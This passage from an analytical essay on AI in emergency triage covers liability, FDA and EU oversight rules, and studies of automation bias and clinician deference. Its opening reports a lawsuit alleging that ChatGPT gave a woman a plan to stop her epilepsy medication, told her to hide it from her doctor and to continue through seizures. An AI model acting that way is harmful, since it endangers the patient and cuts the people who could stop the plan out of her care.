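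A chatbot's advice can also keep patients from consulting a clinician. Gueta (2026), in the ynet article *"Don't Tell the Doctor"*, reports on a lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of a 31-year-old software engineer from Seattle. They allege that she died after following a plan from ChatGPT to stop taking her epilepsy medicine, and that the chatbot told her to hide the plan from her doctor and to continue even when she had seizures. OpenAI said newer versions are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT's advice excluded her doctor, who might have stopped the plan.

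The view that clinicians should decide is hardest to defend when a patient cannot reach one in time, because it gives that patient no help. Without a chatbot, the patient would realistically search the internet or guess. Fewer than half of the people in the British control group chose the right course of action that way, and they tended to underestimate how urgent their situation was. A program that helped them choose better would be worth having even if it was less reliable than a triage nurse. The models of 2024 did not help ordinary users choose better, but later ones might.

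Even then, sending everyone to hospital to be safe would not be a solution, because a chatbot that refers two-thirds of minor cases to a doctor adds to the demand on a health service that already cannot see patients like Ronald in time. Alberta chose to have physicians help with triage. The government announced the programme in January, after a 44-year-old man with chest pain died following a wait of nearly eight hours in an Edmonton emergency room. The programme was operating by November, according to Global News' *Alberta's hospital triage program now in operation* (2026).

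## Who is responsible and what the law requires

In a hospital, unlike at home with a chatbot, a nurse or physician stands between the program and the patient and usually answers for the result. Many people think this is reason enough to leave the decision with clinicians, however accurate the program is. They argue that someone must answer for the decision, that patients must be able to question it, and that choosing between patients involves values as well as facts.

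### Answering for a mistake

If the 57-year-old with the cough waits two hours at level 3 and then collapses, the family can ask the triage nurse why she chose that level. She can explain what she saw, admit a mistake, face her professional regulator and do better next time. A program can't do any of these things, and if it had assigned the level alone, the hospital could blame the developer's design, the developer could blame the hospital's settings, and the family might never learn who was at fault.

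But having a named person to hold responsible may lead to more deaths. Suppose a program recognises 900 of every 1,000 emergencies. Nurses who can overrule it catch 20 of the 100 it misses, but they wrongly lower the urgency of 40 it had caught. The department now recognises 880 emergencies, so 20 fewer patients get prompt care. Few patients who lost prompt care this way would think it was worth it to have someone to hold responsible.

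Accountability also doesn't require a human decision about every patient. The director of a hospital laboratory answers for its analysers, although nobody repeats each potassium test by hand. An emergency department could likewise appoint a senior physician who approves the triage program, monitors its errors and answers for them. The argument from accountability therefore allows a definitive tool as long as someone answers for it.

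The opposite danger is that the person held responsible had no real control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

A triage nurse could easily be blamed for an error she had no way to detect. She has three to five minutes with a patient, the screen already shows level 3, and her managers expect her to keep up with the queue. If she accepts the level and the patient collapses, the record will show that she made the decision. It is fair to hold her responsible for not noticing that the patient was struggling to breathe, but not for a program whose risk estimates were half what they should have been, because nothing at the desk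 would have revealed it.

Elish's argument only rules out holding nurses responsible for the program's errors when they have no real control. A hospital that finds itself in this position can give nurses the time and authority they lack, or it can stop holding them responsible. The argument doesn't show that software should decide alone.

### Who pays for wrong advice

In *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* (2024), Tom Lawton and colleagues warn that the usual way of using such software reduces clinicians to checking its output but leaves them legally accountable for the decision. Clinicians are then liable for recommendations they could neither fully understand nor control.

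In the United States, a court hearing a negligence claim asks whether the clinician met the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent colleague would have done. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen analyzed possible cases and concluded that a physician would probably be liable if harm resulted from following wrong advice that departed from the standard, or from rejecting correct advice that matched it. A physician who provides standard care is largely safe from liability, even if the program correctly recommended something else.

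This gives physicians a reason to ignore a program in the cases where it improves on normal practice. The incentive could reverse if following the program became standard care. A nurse who overrode it and turned out to be wrong would then struggle to defend herself, and clinicians might keep the right to override but seldom feel able to use it.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that healthcare provider groups are lobbying the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This is reasonable for hidden defects such as poor calibration. It would be harder to justify holding a developer liable when a nurse has overruled a correct recommendation, so clinicians who want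 the final decision will have to keep some of the liability.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will be able to claim against a developer without proving negligence, but will still have to show that the program was defective and caused the harm.

### Questioning the decision

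Ashleigh Ronald, the patient in Calgary, could question her care by pressing the nurses for a drip. Patients often know things missing from their records, and they have a strong interest in correcting mistakes. A complaints procedure that takes months cannot help someone who needs treatment within the hour, so an objection in an emergency is only useful if it reaches someone nearby who can change the decision.

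A program can do part of this. It can recalculate when given new information, and it may give its reasons more consistently than a hurried nurse does. However, a patient who insists that something is badly wrong may have no new facts to enter. A nurse can respond by examining the patient again.

A hospital could meet this need by letting software decide and keeping a clinician available for objections, but this would favour people who, like Ronald, know what to ask for. An unconscious patient cannot object, and one who is confused, frightened or speaks another language may not manage to. This is a good reason for a clinician to see every patient. It is a weaker reason for letting the clinician overrule the program in either direction, because silent patients need someone to notice when the program has rated their case too low.

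### Choosing between patients

Moving one patient up the queue moves others down, and deciding who should go first takes value judgments as well as facts. A person with a kidney stone may be in agony but in no danger, while the next patient feels fairly well but has a small chance of a heart attack. Under the ESI, severe pain can qualify a patient for level 2. The outcomes TriageGO predicts do not include pain, so a patient in great pain who is likely to go home the same day could score low on all of them. Whoever chose those outcomes made a value judgment, and a nurse who overrides the program because of a patient's pain is making a different one.

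Human judgment is not obviously better for making these choices. As with the weight given to a missed emergency, a hospital can set its priorities once, in public, and have a program apply them. A published rule is easier to criticise than thousands of private judgments. Nurses who weigh values case by case may also bring in preferences that nobody would approve if they were written down. The higher risk of under-triage for Black patients in the Californian hospitals is a reason to worry about this.

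The argument from values therefore supports giving people authority over the rules, but only sometimes over individual cases. Discretion still matters when the people who wrote the rule did not foresee a patient's situation. For example, a dying patient may want a quiet room more than a fast scan, and that preference can't be inferred from a probability of admission.

### A rule for disagreements

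None of these arguments gives a clinician an unlimited veto over a more accurate program. When the clinician and the program disagree, some philosophers would have the clinician defer to the program because it performs better, and others would let the clinician overrule any output he or she cannot verify. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a compromise they call the "rule of disagreement".

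Under this rule, the physician makes a diagnosis before consulting the program. If the program's diagnosis matches, the physician can treat the diagnosis as justified and go ahead. If it differs, the physician asks another physician. The program provides many of the routine second opinions and physicians settle the disputed cases, so a person remains responsible throughout.

The rule partly addresses the objection about accuracy, because the physician cannot simply dismiss the program's diagnosis. But if the program is right more often than either physician, the second physician may only help the first overrule it.

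The rule would also be very demanding at the triage desk. In the Thessaloniki study by Nedos and colleagues, even the closest model's ratings differed from the physicians' for about two in five patients, so the rule would have required about 16,000 second opinions. A hospital could limit it to disagreements of two levels or more, but it would then miss the patient with the cough, whose correct level was only one step away. An emergency department would also need an interim rule for patients waiting for the second physician, such as acting on the more urgent answer.

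Agreement causes a different problem. Jongsma and Sand argue in *Agree to disagree*, a reply to Kempt and Nagel, that if a disagreement between a person and an AI needs justifying, an agreement does too. This matters when a label such as "frequent visitor" misleads both the nurse and the model, because under the rule nobody looks again when they agree.

The order of the steps is also essential. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, acknowledge that physicians may be tempted to look at the program's diagnosis first and then fit their own to it. They suggest software that responds only after the physician has committed to a diagnosis, and they also appeal to physicians' professional ethics. The software restriction seems more dependable on a busy shift.

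### The American line

US regulation depends largely on whether a program counts as a medical device. Makers of devices have to meet FDA requirements, which for many products include a review before sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
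- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional, or gives that professional recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. Nurses count as health professionals.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

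Software that fails any one of these criteria remains a device. A triage risk model might pass the first two, because the FDA does not generally treat single readings of vital signs as a pattern. A program that analysed hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings would fail. The main obstacle is the requirement for independent review. The FDA does not consider software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to meet it, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time for that review.

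Part of the FDA's reasoning is automation bias, in which a professional follows wrong advice from software or fails to act because the software gave no prompt. The FDA says this bias increases when a situation requires urgent action. Its only citation on the subject is a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference, so experiments with clinicians are a better guide to the size of the effect.

The guidance includes pairs of similar programs that the FDA treats differently. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for the programs in the left-hand column if they meet its other conditions.

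| No enforcement intended | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart and circulatory events | Predicts the risk of such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

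The FDA also classes alerts for stroke or sepsis as devices, along with programs that flag possible heart attacks from ECG reports and blood results, and algorithms that indicate whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre. It gives no example of software that recommends an ESI level, but triage almost certainly counts as time-sensitive, because a nurse decides in a few minutes, partly to find the patients who cannot wait. A list of possible diagnoses, like the one o1 produced in the Boston study, could escape regulation if the physician had time to examine the reasoning behind it, but probably not during a resuscitation.

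Law firms read the January 2026 guidance differently. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* treats it as loosening the rules, because the FDA removed its discussion of automation and time pressure from the criterion about recommendations. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* emphasises that software for time-critical decisions is still a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift towards deregulation.

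For emergency care, the FDA's text supports the stricter reading. The agency still considers automation and time pressure under the criterion on independent review, and software has to meet all four criteria. Some of the confusion came from the 6 January version, which kept a reference to time-critical decisions under the recommendations criterion. A law firm writing in the National Law Review suspected this was an oversight. The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January and deleted leftover wording of this kind.

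The main change is that the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements for software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. The agency does not explain in the guidance how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

Classifying diagnostic AI as a medical device obliges its maker to satisfy the FDA's requirements, but does not require hospitals to let a clinician decide. The agency could in principle authorise a tool that decides on its own. When a clinician has too little time for review, this approach subjects the software to closer scrutiny but does not give the clinician more time.

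The guidance is non-binding and largely leaves open what counts as adequate review. The FDA lists what the professional should be able to see, including the intended patients, the required inputs, how the developer built and tested the algorithm, and whether any of the patient's data are missing, but it sets no minimum time for studying this information. The legal criterion also concerns what the software is intended to enable, so a program could meet it even if the nurses on a particular shift never looked at the explanation. Usability testing might reveal that they don't look, but the FDA says only that developers may need such testing in some cases.

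### Software for patients

The exemption covers only software that advises professionals. The FDA states that software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers meets the definition of a device, although under other policies the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some functions. Whether a product is a device also depends on its intended use, so OpenAI's disclaimer for ChatGPT Health could matter legally.

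MedTech Dive reports that consumer tools are spreading while no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, describes a possible exception. UpDoc combines an LLM conversation with a fixed protocol under a clinician's supervision, and the FDA cleared it in December 2025. Meanwhile, patients use general chatbots that have not gone through such review.

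On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on regulating medical devices that use generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the paper's topics, which include risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The FDA proposes rating each function on two scales: how far it goes, from giving information, through directing the user towards an action, to acting with or without supervision, and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

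Innolitics gives some of the FDA's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rate as low risk, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain would rate as high risk, even though both only provide information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rate as lower risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

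A disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" would not change the risk rating much, because it would not make the output less directive. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA thinks an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". The FDA is also considering a higher risk rating for functions that patients use, because patients cannot check the output. The British experiment supports this concern.

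Two other proposals are relevant to the dispute over ChatGPT Health. Under the first, the FDA would assess realistic conversations as well as single answers, since a chat that starts with general information can end by telling the user what to do. Under the second, it would count unnecessary referrals as well as missed emergencies, so a chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would score badly.

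These ideas may take years to become rules. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* web page says that the paper is for discussion only and does not change policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not settle whether a particular function is a device at all, and a general chatbot's regulatory status depends on that. Covington also notes that the FDA has not described how much scrutiny each combination of ratings would bring. The two scales distinguish supervised from autonomous action, but a developer cannot tell from them how closely a clinician must supervise.

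### The European line

Point 5(d) of Annex III to the European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists as high-risk the systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for dispatching ambulances and other first responders, or triage patients in emergency healthcare. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

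This goes further than the American approach because it places duties on the hospital and gives the overseer the power to override the system. Yet Article 14 does not require a person to approve each triage level. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, it requires at least two people to confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, so the legislators could have required similar confirmation for triage. A program that ordered the queue by itself might comply if a competent nurse could monitor it and step in, provided that this oversight was enough for the risks involved.

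Article 86 of the Act also gives some support to patients who want to question a decision, because anyone it significantly affects can obtain an explanation of the system's role in it. The explanation may help a family find out what went wrong, but it will rarely arrive in time to change which patient gets a bed.

Most of the duties on high-risk systems are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI within regulated products such as medical devices. The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists these delays as 16 and 12 months respectively.

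Much triage software will also be a medical device, so it will fall into both groups. The amending regulation clarifies that the maker should then follow the assessment procedure for devices. It gives no separate date for such software, so the earlier date seems the safer assumption.

Other provisions could weaken or delay the duty of oversight for particular products:

- A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An LLM-based tool might lose the exemption quickly if its developer kept replacing the underlying model.
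- By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection. It can then limit some of the Act's requirements for AI in those products, and Article 14 is among the requirements it can limit.
- A proposal that the European Commission published in December 2025 would revise the law on medical devices. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) explains that it would move devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, where most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly. The July amendments moved machinery in this way and left medical devices where they were. How a later move would affect triage software, which Annex III lists separately, is unclear.

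Even when Article 14 applies in full, each hospital will have to decide what effective oversight means at a triage desk. The article doesn't limit how many patients one nurse can oversee or set a minimum time for each. It requires that the nurse be able to override the program, but a nurse who never does so may be getting good advice from it or may have stopped checking. Technical standards could fill some of these gaps, and their delay was one reason for the postponement.

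### What the professions ask for

Professional bodies go further than either legal system in keeping decisions with clinicians, but they do not all mean the same clinicians. The All Emergency Medicine AI Summit calls for physicians to keep authority over patient care. Proehl's statement for the Emergency Nurses Association requires a competent clinician's real-time judgment in triage, which nurses perform in most US departments. The World Medical Association has used the term "augmented intelligence" since 2019 to stress that such systems should assist physicians, not replace them. The AMA, the largest association of US doctors, has called on the FDA for risk-based oversight that also supports responsible innovation.

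The difference matters when a nurse and a program disagree. Under Proehl's statement, the program cannot replace the nurse's judgment. The Summit's principle does not make clear whether a nurse can overrule the program or has to find a physician first. If a hospital required a physician every time, a nurse in a busy department would have little practical power to correct a mistake.

These organisations represent the people whose authority is at stake, so their agreement is not independent evidence that clinicians' review makes patients safer. Their statements are more useful as descriptions of what clinicians are willing to take responsibility for. Proehl's requirement of involvement in real time is the most specific, because it rules out letting software decide while clinicians only audit the results the next day. It does not specify what the nurse must examine before looking at the recommendation,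 or for how long, so a nurse who glanced at "level 3" and pressed "accept" could still claim to have been involved in real time.

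## How clinicians respond to right and wrong advice

Keeping a clinician in charge protects patients from a program's mistakes only if the clinician notices them, and it harms patients when the clinician rejects good advice. Researchers have measured both failures, mostly with written or simulated cases and occasionally in real emergency care.

### Why people accept wrong advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. At triage, it could lead a nurse to accept level 3 for the 57-year-old with the cough, or to overlook a danger that the program did not flag.

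Wrong advice is hardest to catch when checking it takes as much work as making the diagnosis without it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests this may be one reason AI has helped clinicians more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at that spot, but a physician who receives a diagnosis in a paragraph has to reason through the case again.

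Wrong advice can mislead clinicians even when they are reading images. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

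In a smaller study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. A triage program that flags some patients could similarly make nurses less alert to the ones it doesn't flag.

Time pressure could make both problems worse, because checking takes time. Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, a registry entry for a ChatGPT trial, lists a preference for efficiency over thoroughness, fatigue during long shifts and lower vigilance in difficult cases among the likely causes. Fluent text may add to the effect, since it can sound more certain than the evidence behind it warrants. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

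### Physicians trained to question the model

Training is an obvious remedy. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) as well as conventional sources. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, while the other half got versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

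The physicians who received unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with planted errors.

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points implies a gap of about 23 points on the cases with errors. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group did so. The effect on physicians who read a wrong recommendation was therefore probably even larger.

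The trial had no group without AI, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from harmful advice and how much from the lack of good advice. Physicians given the flawed recommendations may have done no worse than they would have alone. As Sánchez points out, there was no untrained group either, so nobody can tell whether the course helped. The course did not make these physicians reliable at catching errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later test of a behavioural nudge as another remedy.

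In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Shimizu and Adam Rodman, who also worked on the Boston study of o1, argue that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. Sánchez describes an experiment that supports their argument. Researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and the physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

If clinicians are misled as easily by colleagues as by software, that risk gives a hospital no reason to distrust software more than a human adviser. But it does not make the clinician's review a better safeguard. A nurse who accepts a triage level that is too low has still under-triaged the patient, whether it came from a program or a colleague. A program can also give the same wrong advice at every hospital that uses it, while a colleague's mistake usually affects one patient.

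Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu propose four zones to guide when a clinician should defer to a model, scrutinise its output or collaborate with it. This is more realistic than expecting clinicians to be equally vigilant about everything. But a triage nurse would need to know a patient's zone before anyone knew what was wrong, so the hospital would probably have to assign the zones in advance.

*Human AI dyads need new evaluation models*, a summary of a 2026 paper by Rodman and Zwaan, recommends asking whether a clinician and an AI together reason better than a clinician alone. That is a fair test of whether to introduce an advisory tool. Judging whether the clinician should keep the final decision also requires a comparison with the AI alone.

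### Telling good advice from bad

A clinician who reviews advice well should move towards it when it is right and resist it when it is wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) provides figures for a rough check of this. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, all difficult cases. In 140 consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it ran in the background without showing the doctor anything.

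When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors who could not see it gave that diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.09). Doctors would evidently have made many of the same mistakes on their own, so the 29 cases cannot all be attributed to blind trust in the assistant.

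Assuming the suggestion was right in all the remaining consultations, the doctors agreed with it in 73 of 89 (82%) when they could see it and in 47 of 73 (64%) when they could not. Agreement was therefore 16 to 18 percentage points higher when the advice was displayed, whether the advice was right or wrong. With numbers this small, the similarity between the two increases could be due to chance, but there is no sign here that the doctors could tell good suggestions from bad ones. They still benefited overall because the assistant was right more often than wrong. Their final answers included the correct diagnosis in 75% of consultations with the display and 65% without it.

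These results call for some caution because at least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, and the unassisted doctors could not look anything up. On the easiest quarter of cases, doctors did 7.7 points worse with the assistant. But the researchers ranked difficulty by how well unassisted doctors had done, which alone would tend to make the assistant look worse on easy cases and better on hard ones.

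In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each accepted or rejected an AI's recommendations for 21 short written cases. The recommendations for 11 of the cases were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones (16%). The 112 rejections include 26 instances in which a participant did not answer in time.

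On average, participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the correct ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones. A hospital therefore cannot predict how its nurses will act from how much they say they trust a program, although these averages do not show whether the same person doubted a recommendation and then accepted it.

Whether review of this quality helps depends on how often the program is wrong. In the experiment it was wrong more than half the time, so stopping half of its errors outweighed the loss of some good advice. If a program were instead right about 900 of 1,000 patients, and nurses accepted and rejected its advice at the same rates, they would stop 50 of its 100 errors but reject about 148 correct recommendations. If each of those rejections led to a mistake, review at these rates would prevent more errors than it caused only when the program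 was wrong for more than a quarter of patients.

This calculation has two weaknesses. Nurses who rarely saw a program fail would probably reject less of its advice, good and bad. The calculation also counts all errors equally. If the 50 errors were missed emergencies and most of the 148 were patients moved up a level unnecessarily, the review could still be worthwhile.

Some clinicians are better than others at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. In a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, cited by Choudhury and colleagues, 223 dermatologists classifying images in their own specialty relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice and mostly trusted their own judgment. A triage nurse sees every kind of complaint and is less often an expert in the one at hand.

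Even an excellent reviewer cannot detect some failures. Hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis alert called the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw these alerts one patient at a time, so they could not see the overall pattern.

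### When clinicians ignore good advice

The best-known example of the opposite failure comes from Copenhagen. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software that analyzed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. When the software identified a possible cardiac arrest, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Dispatchers who saw an alert could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a second vehicle with a physician.

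Among the confirmed cardiac arrests that the software had flagged, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, but the difference was not significant. On average, the alert appeared about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest, yet they were no faster with it than without it. In 22 calls, the dispatcher did not recognise the arrest despite a correct alert.

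The dispatchers had some reason to doubt the alerts. Of the 2,581 calls assigned to show one, 2,122 (82%) did not involve a confirmed cardiac arrest. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* adds that the tool did not explain its predictions, so dispatchers could not check whether it had detected a real sign of cardiac arrest.

Even so, ignoring the alerts was probably worse than following them. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that acting on every alert in both groups would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, a 2.7% rise in urgent dispatches. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest caught. By the threshold model, dispatchers should have followed the alerts if missing a cardiac arrest does more than 28 times as much harm as sending an ambulance unnecessarily. It very likely does, unless ambulances are so scarce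 that another patient in danger has to wait.

A Swedish trial had a more encouraging result. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied 1,245 situations in which several low-priority patients were waiting and an ambulance became free. In half of them, chosen at random, a mark on the dispatcher's screen showed which patient was at highest risk according to the model. The ambulance went first to the sickest patient, judged by vital signs measured later, in 68.3% of situations with the mark and 62.5% without it.

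The result only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.047), and the researchers stopped before their planned sample of 1,500. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found no other randomised trials of AI in dispatch since 2021 and rated the Swedish one at high risk of bias. The difference between the two settings may still be instructive. The Swedish model helped dispatchers choose between patients, which they already had to do, whereas in Copenhagen a warning that was usually false appeared in the middle of a phone call.

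The usual starting point for diagnosis is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty US physicians, only five of them in emergency medicine, worked through up to six written cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have gained so little because they dismissed correct suggestions or because they wrote poor prompts. The researchers had refined their own prompt through several versions before testing the model alone.

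Later results for doctors working with AI have been somewhat better. Cusacovich and colleagues cite a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient-care tasks, and newer studies suggesting that the gains depend on training or on a structured way of working with the model. In their own experiment, doctors with the assistant did about as well as the assistant alone.

In a *JAMA* essay described in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians, having physicians correct it will probably make care worse. Their main evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Pairing people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the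 AI alone. They suggest that one cause is algorithm aversion, a tendency, strongest among experts, to override algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate. In *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage*, emergency physicians who tried diagnostic support at triage likewise tended not to see themselves as the clinicians who would benefit from it.

The meta-analysis is strong evidence against giving clinicians an unlimited veto where a program is better at the whole decision. It is less clear that any program is yet better in emergency care. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence for AI's superiority comes from simulations. Two of the four have a financial stake in the answer. Neal Khosla runs the company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

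Working with AI has also improved clinicians' results in real care. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists. The trial did not test the AI alone, so we cannot tell from it whether the radiologists added anything to what the AI would have achieved by itself.

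Clinicians can also miss good advice by never asking for it. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) tested SHAKED, a system built on several LLMs, in a busy emergency department for four weeks. Yesil (2026) reports in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* that expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but physicians' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a physician would open it by 28%. At that rate, a physician with an even chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a one in five chance four hours later.

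Yesil blames fatigue. The figures would also fit a department that gets busier during the day, or physicians who see fewer new patients near the end of a shift. Some of the decline over the four weeks may have come from physicians choosing sensibly when to use the system, because they used it more for radiology consultations, where they may have found it most helpful. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours whether or not their unit had the program, so it is unclear whether physicians who ignored it lost anything. A falling rate of use does not show when AI is useful to clinicians, and *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluations built on measures such as trust and reliance often fail in the same way.

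Tired clinicians may miss correct advice or accept wrong advice, depending on which takes less effort. If they have to open a program to get its advice, they may do without it. If the program has already filled in a triage level, it is easiest to leave it unchanged.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer needs enough skill to reach an independent judgment, and that skill could fade if a program does most of the work. Sánchez found only one study that measured this directly. Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI, before and after their four Polish centres introduced it to detect growths. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of these procedures during the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% during the three months after.

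A drop of about a fifth in so short a time would be alarming if the AI caused it. The study compared two periods without randomisation, so a change in the mix of patients could also have contributed, although the association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. The study cannot show whether the loss lasts. It also cannot show whether nurses who use a triage program would lose skill in the same way, because spotting a growth on a moving image is a different task from questioning and examining a patient.

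At triage, a loss of skill would matter even if the program were excellent, because programs sometimes stop working. During the trial, the Copenhagen software processed only 75% of the emergency calls because its servers were overloaded, and dispatchers handled the rest unaided. A nurse who had rarely chosen a triage level without a suggestion might struggle during such a failure. She would also be less able to recognise a bad suggestion when the program was working.

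Emanuel and his co-authors see the evidence of fading skill as another reason to expect that physicians will hold AI back, while those who want the final decision to stay with clinicians can see it as a reason to make sure clinicians keep practicing their skills. If the effect is real and lasting, a hospital cannot assume a review that works when the program is introduced will still work several years later.

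### From written cases to a busy department

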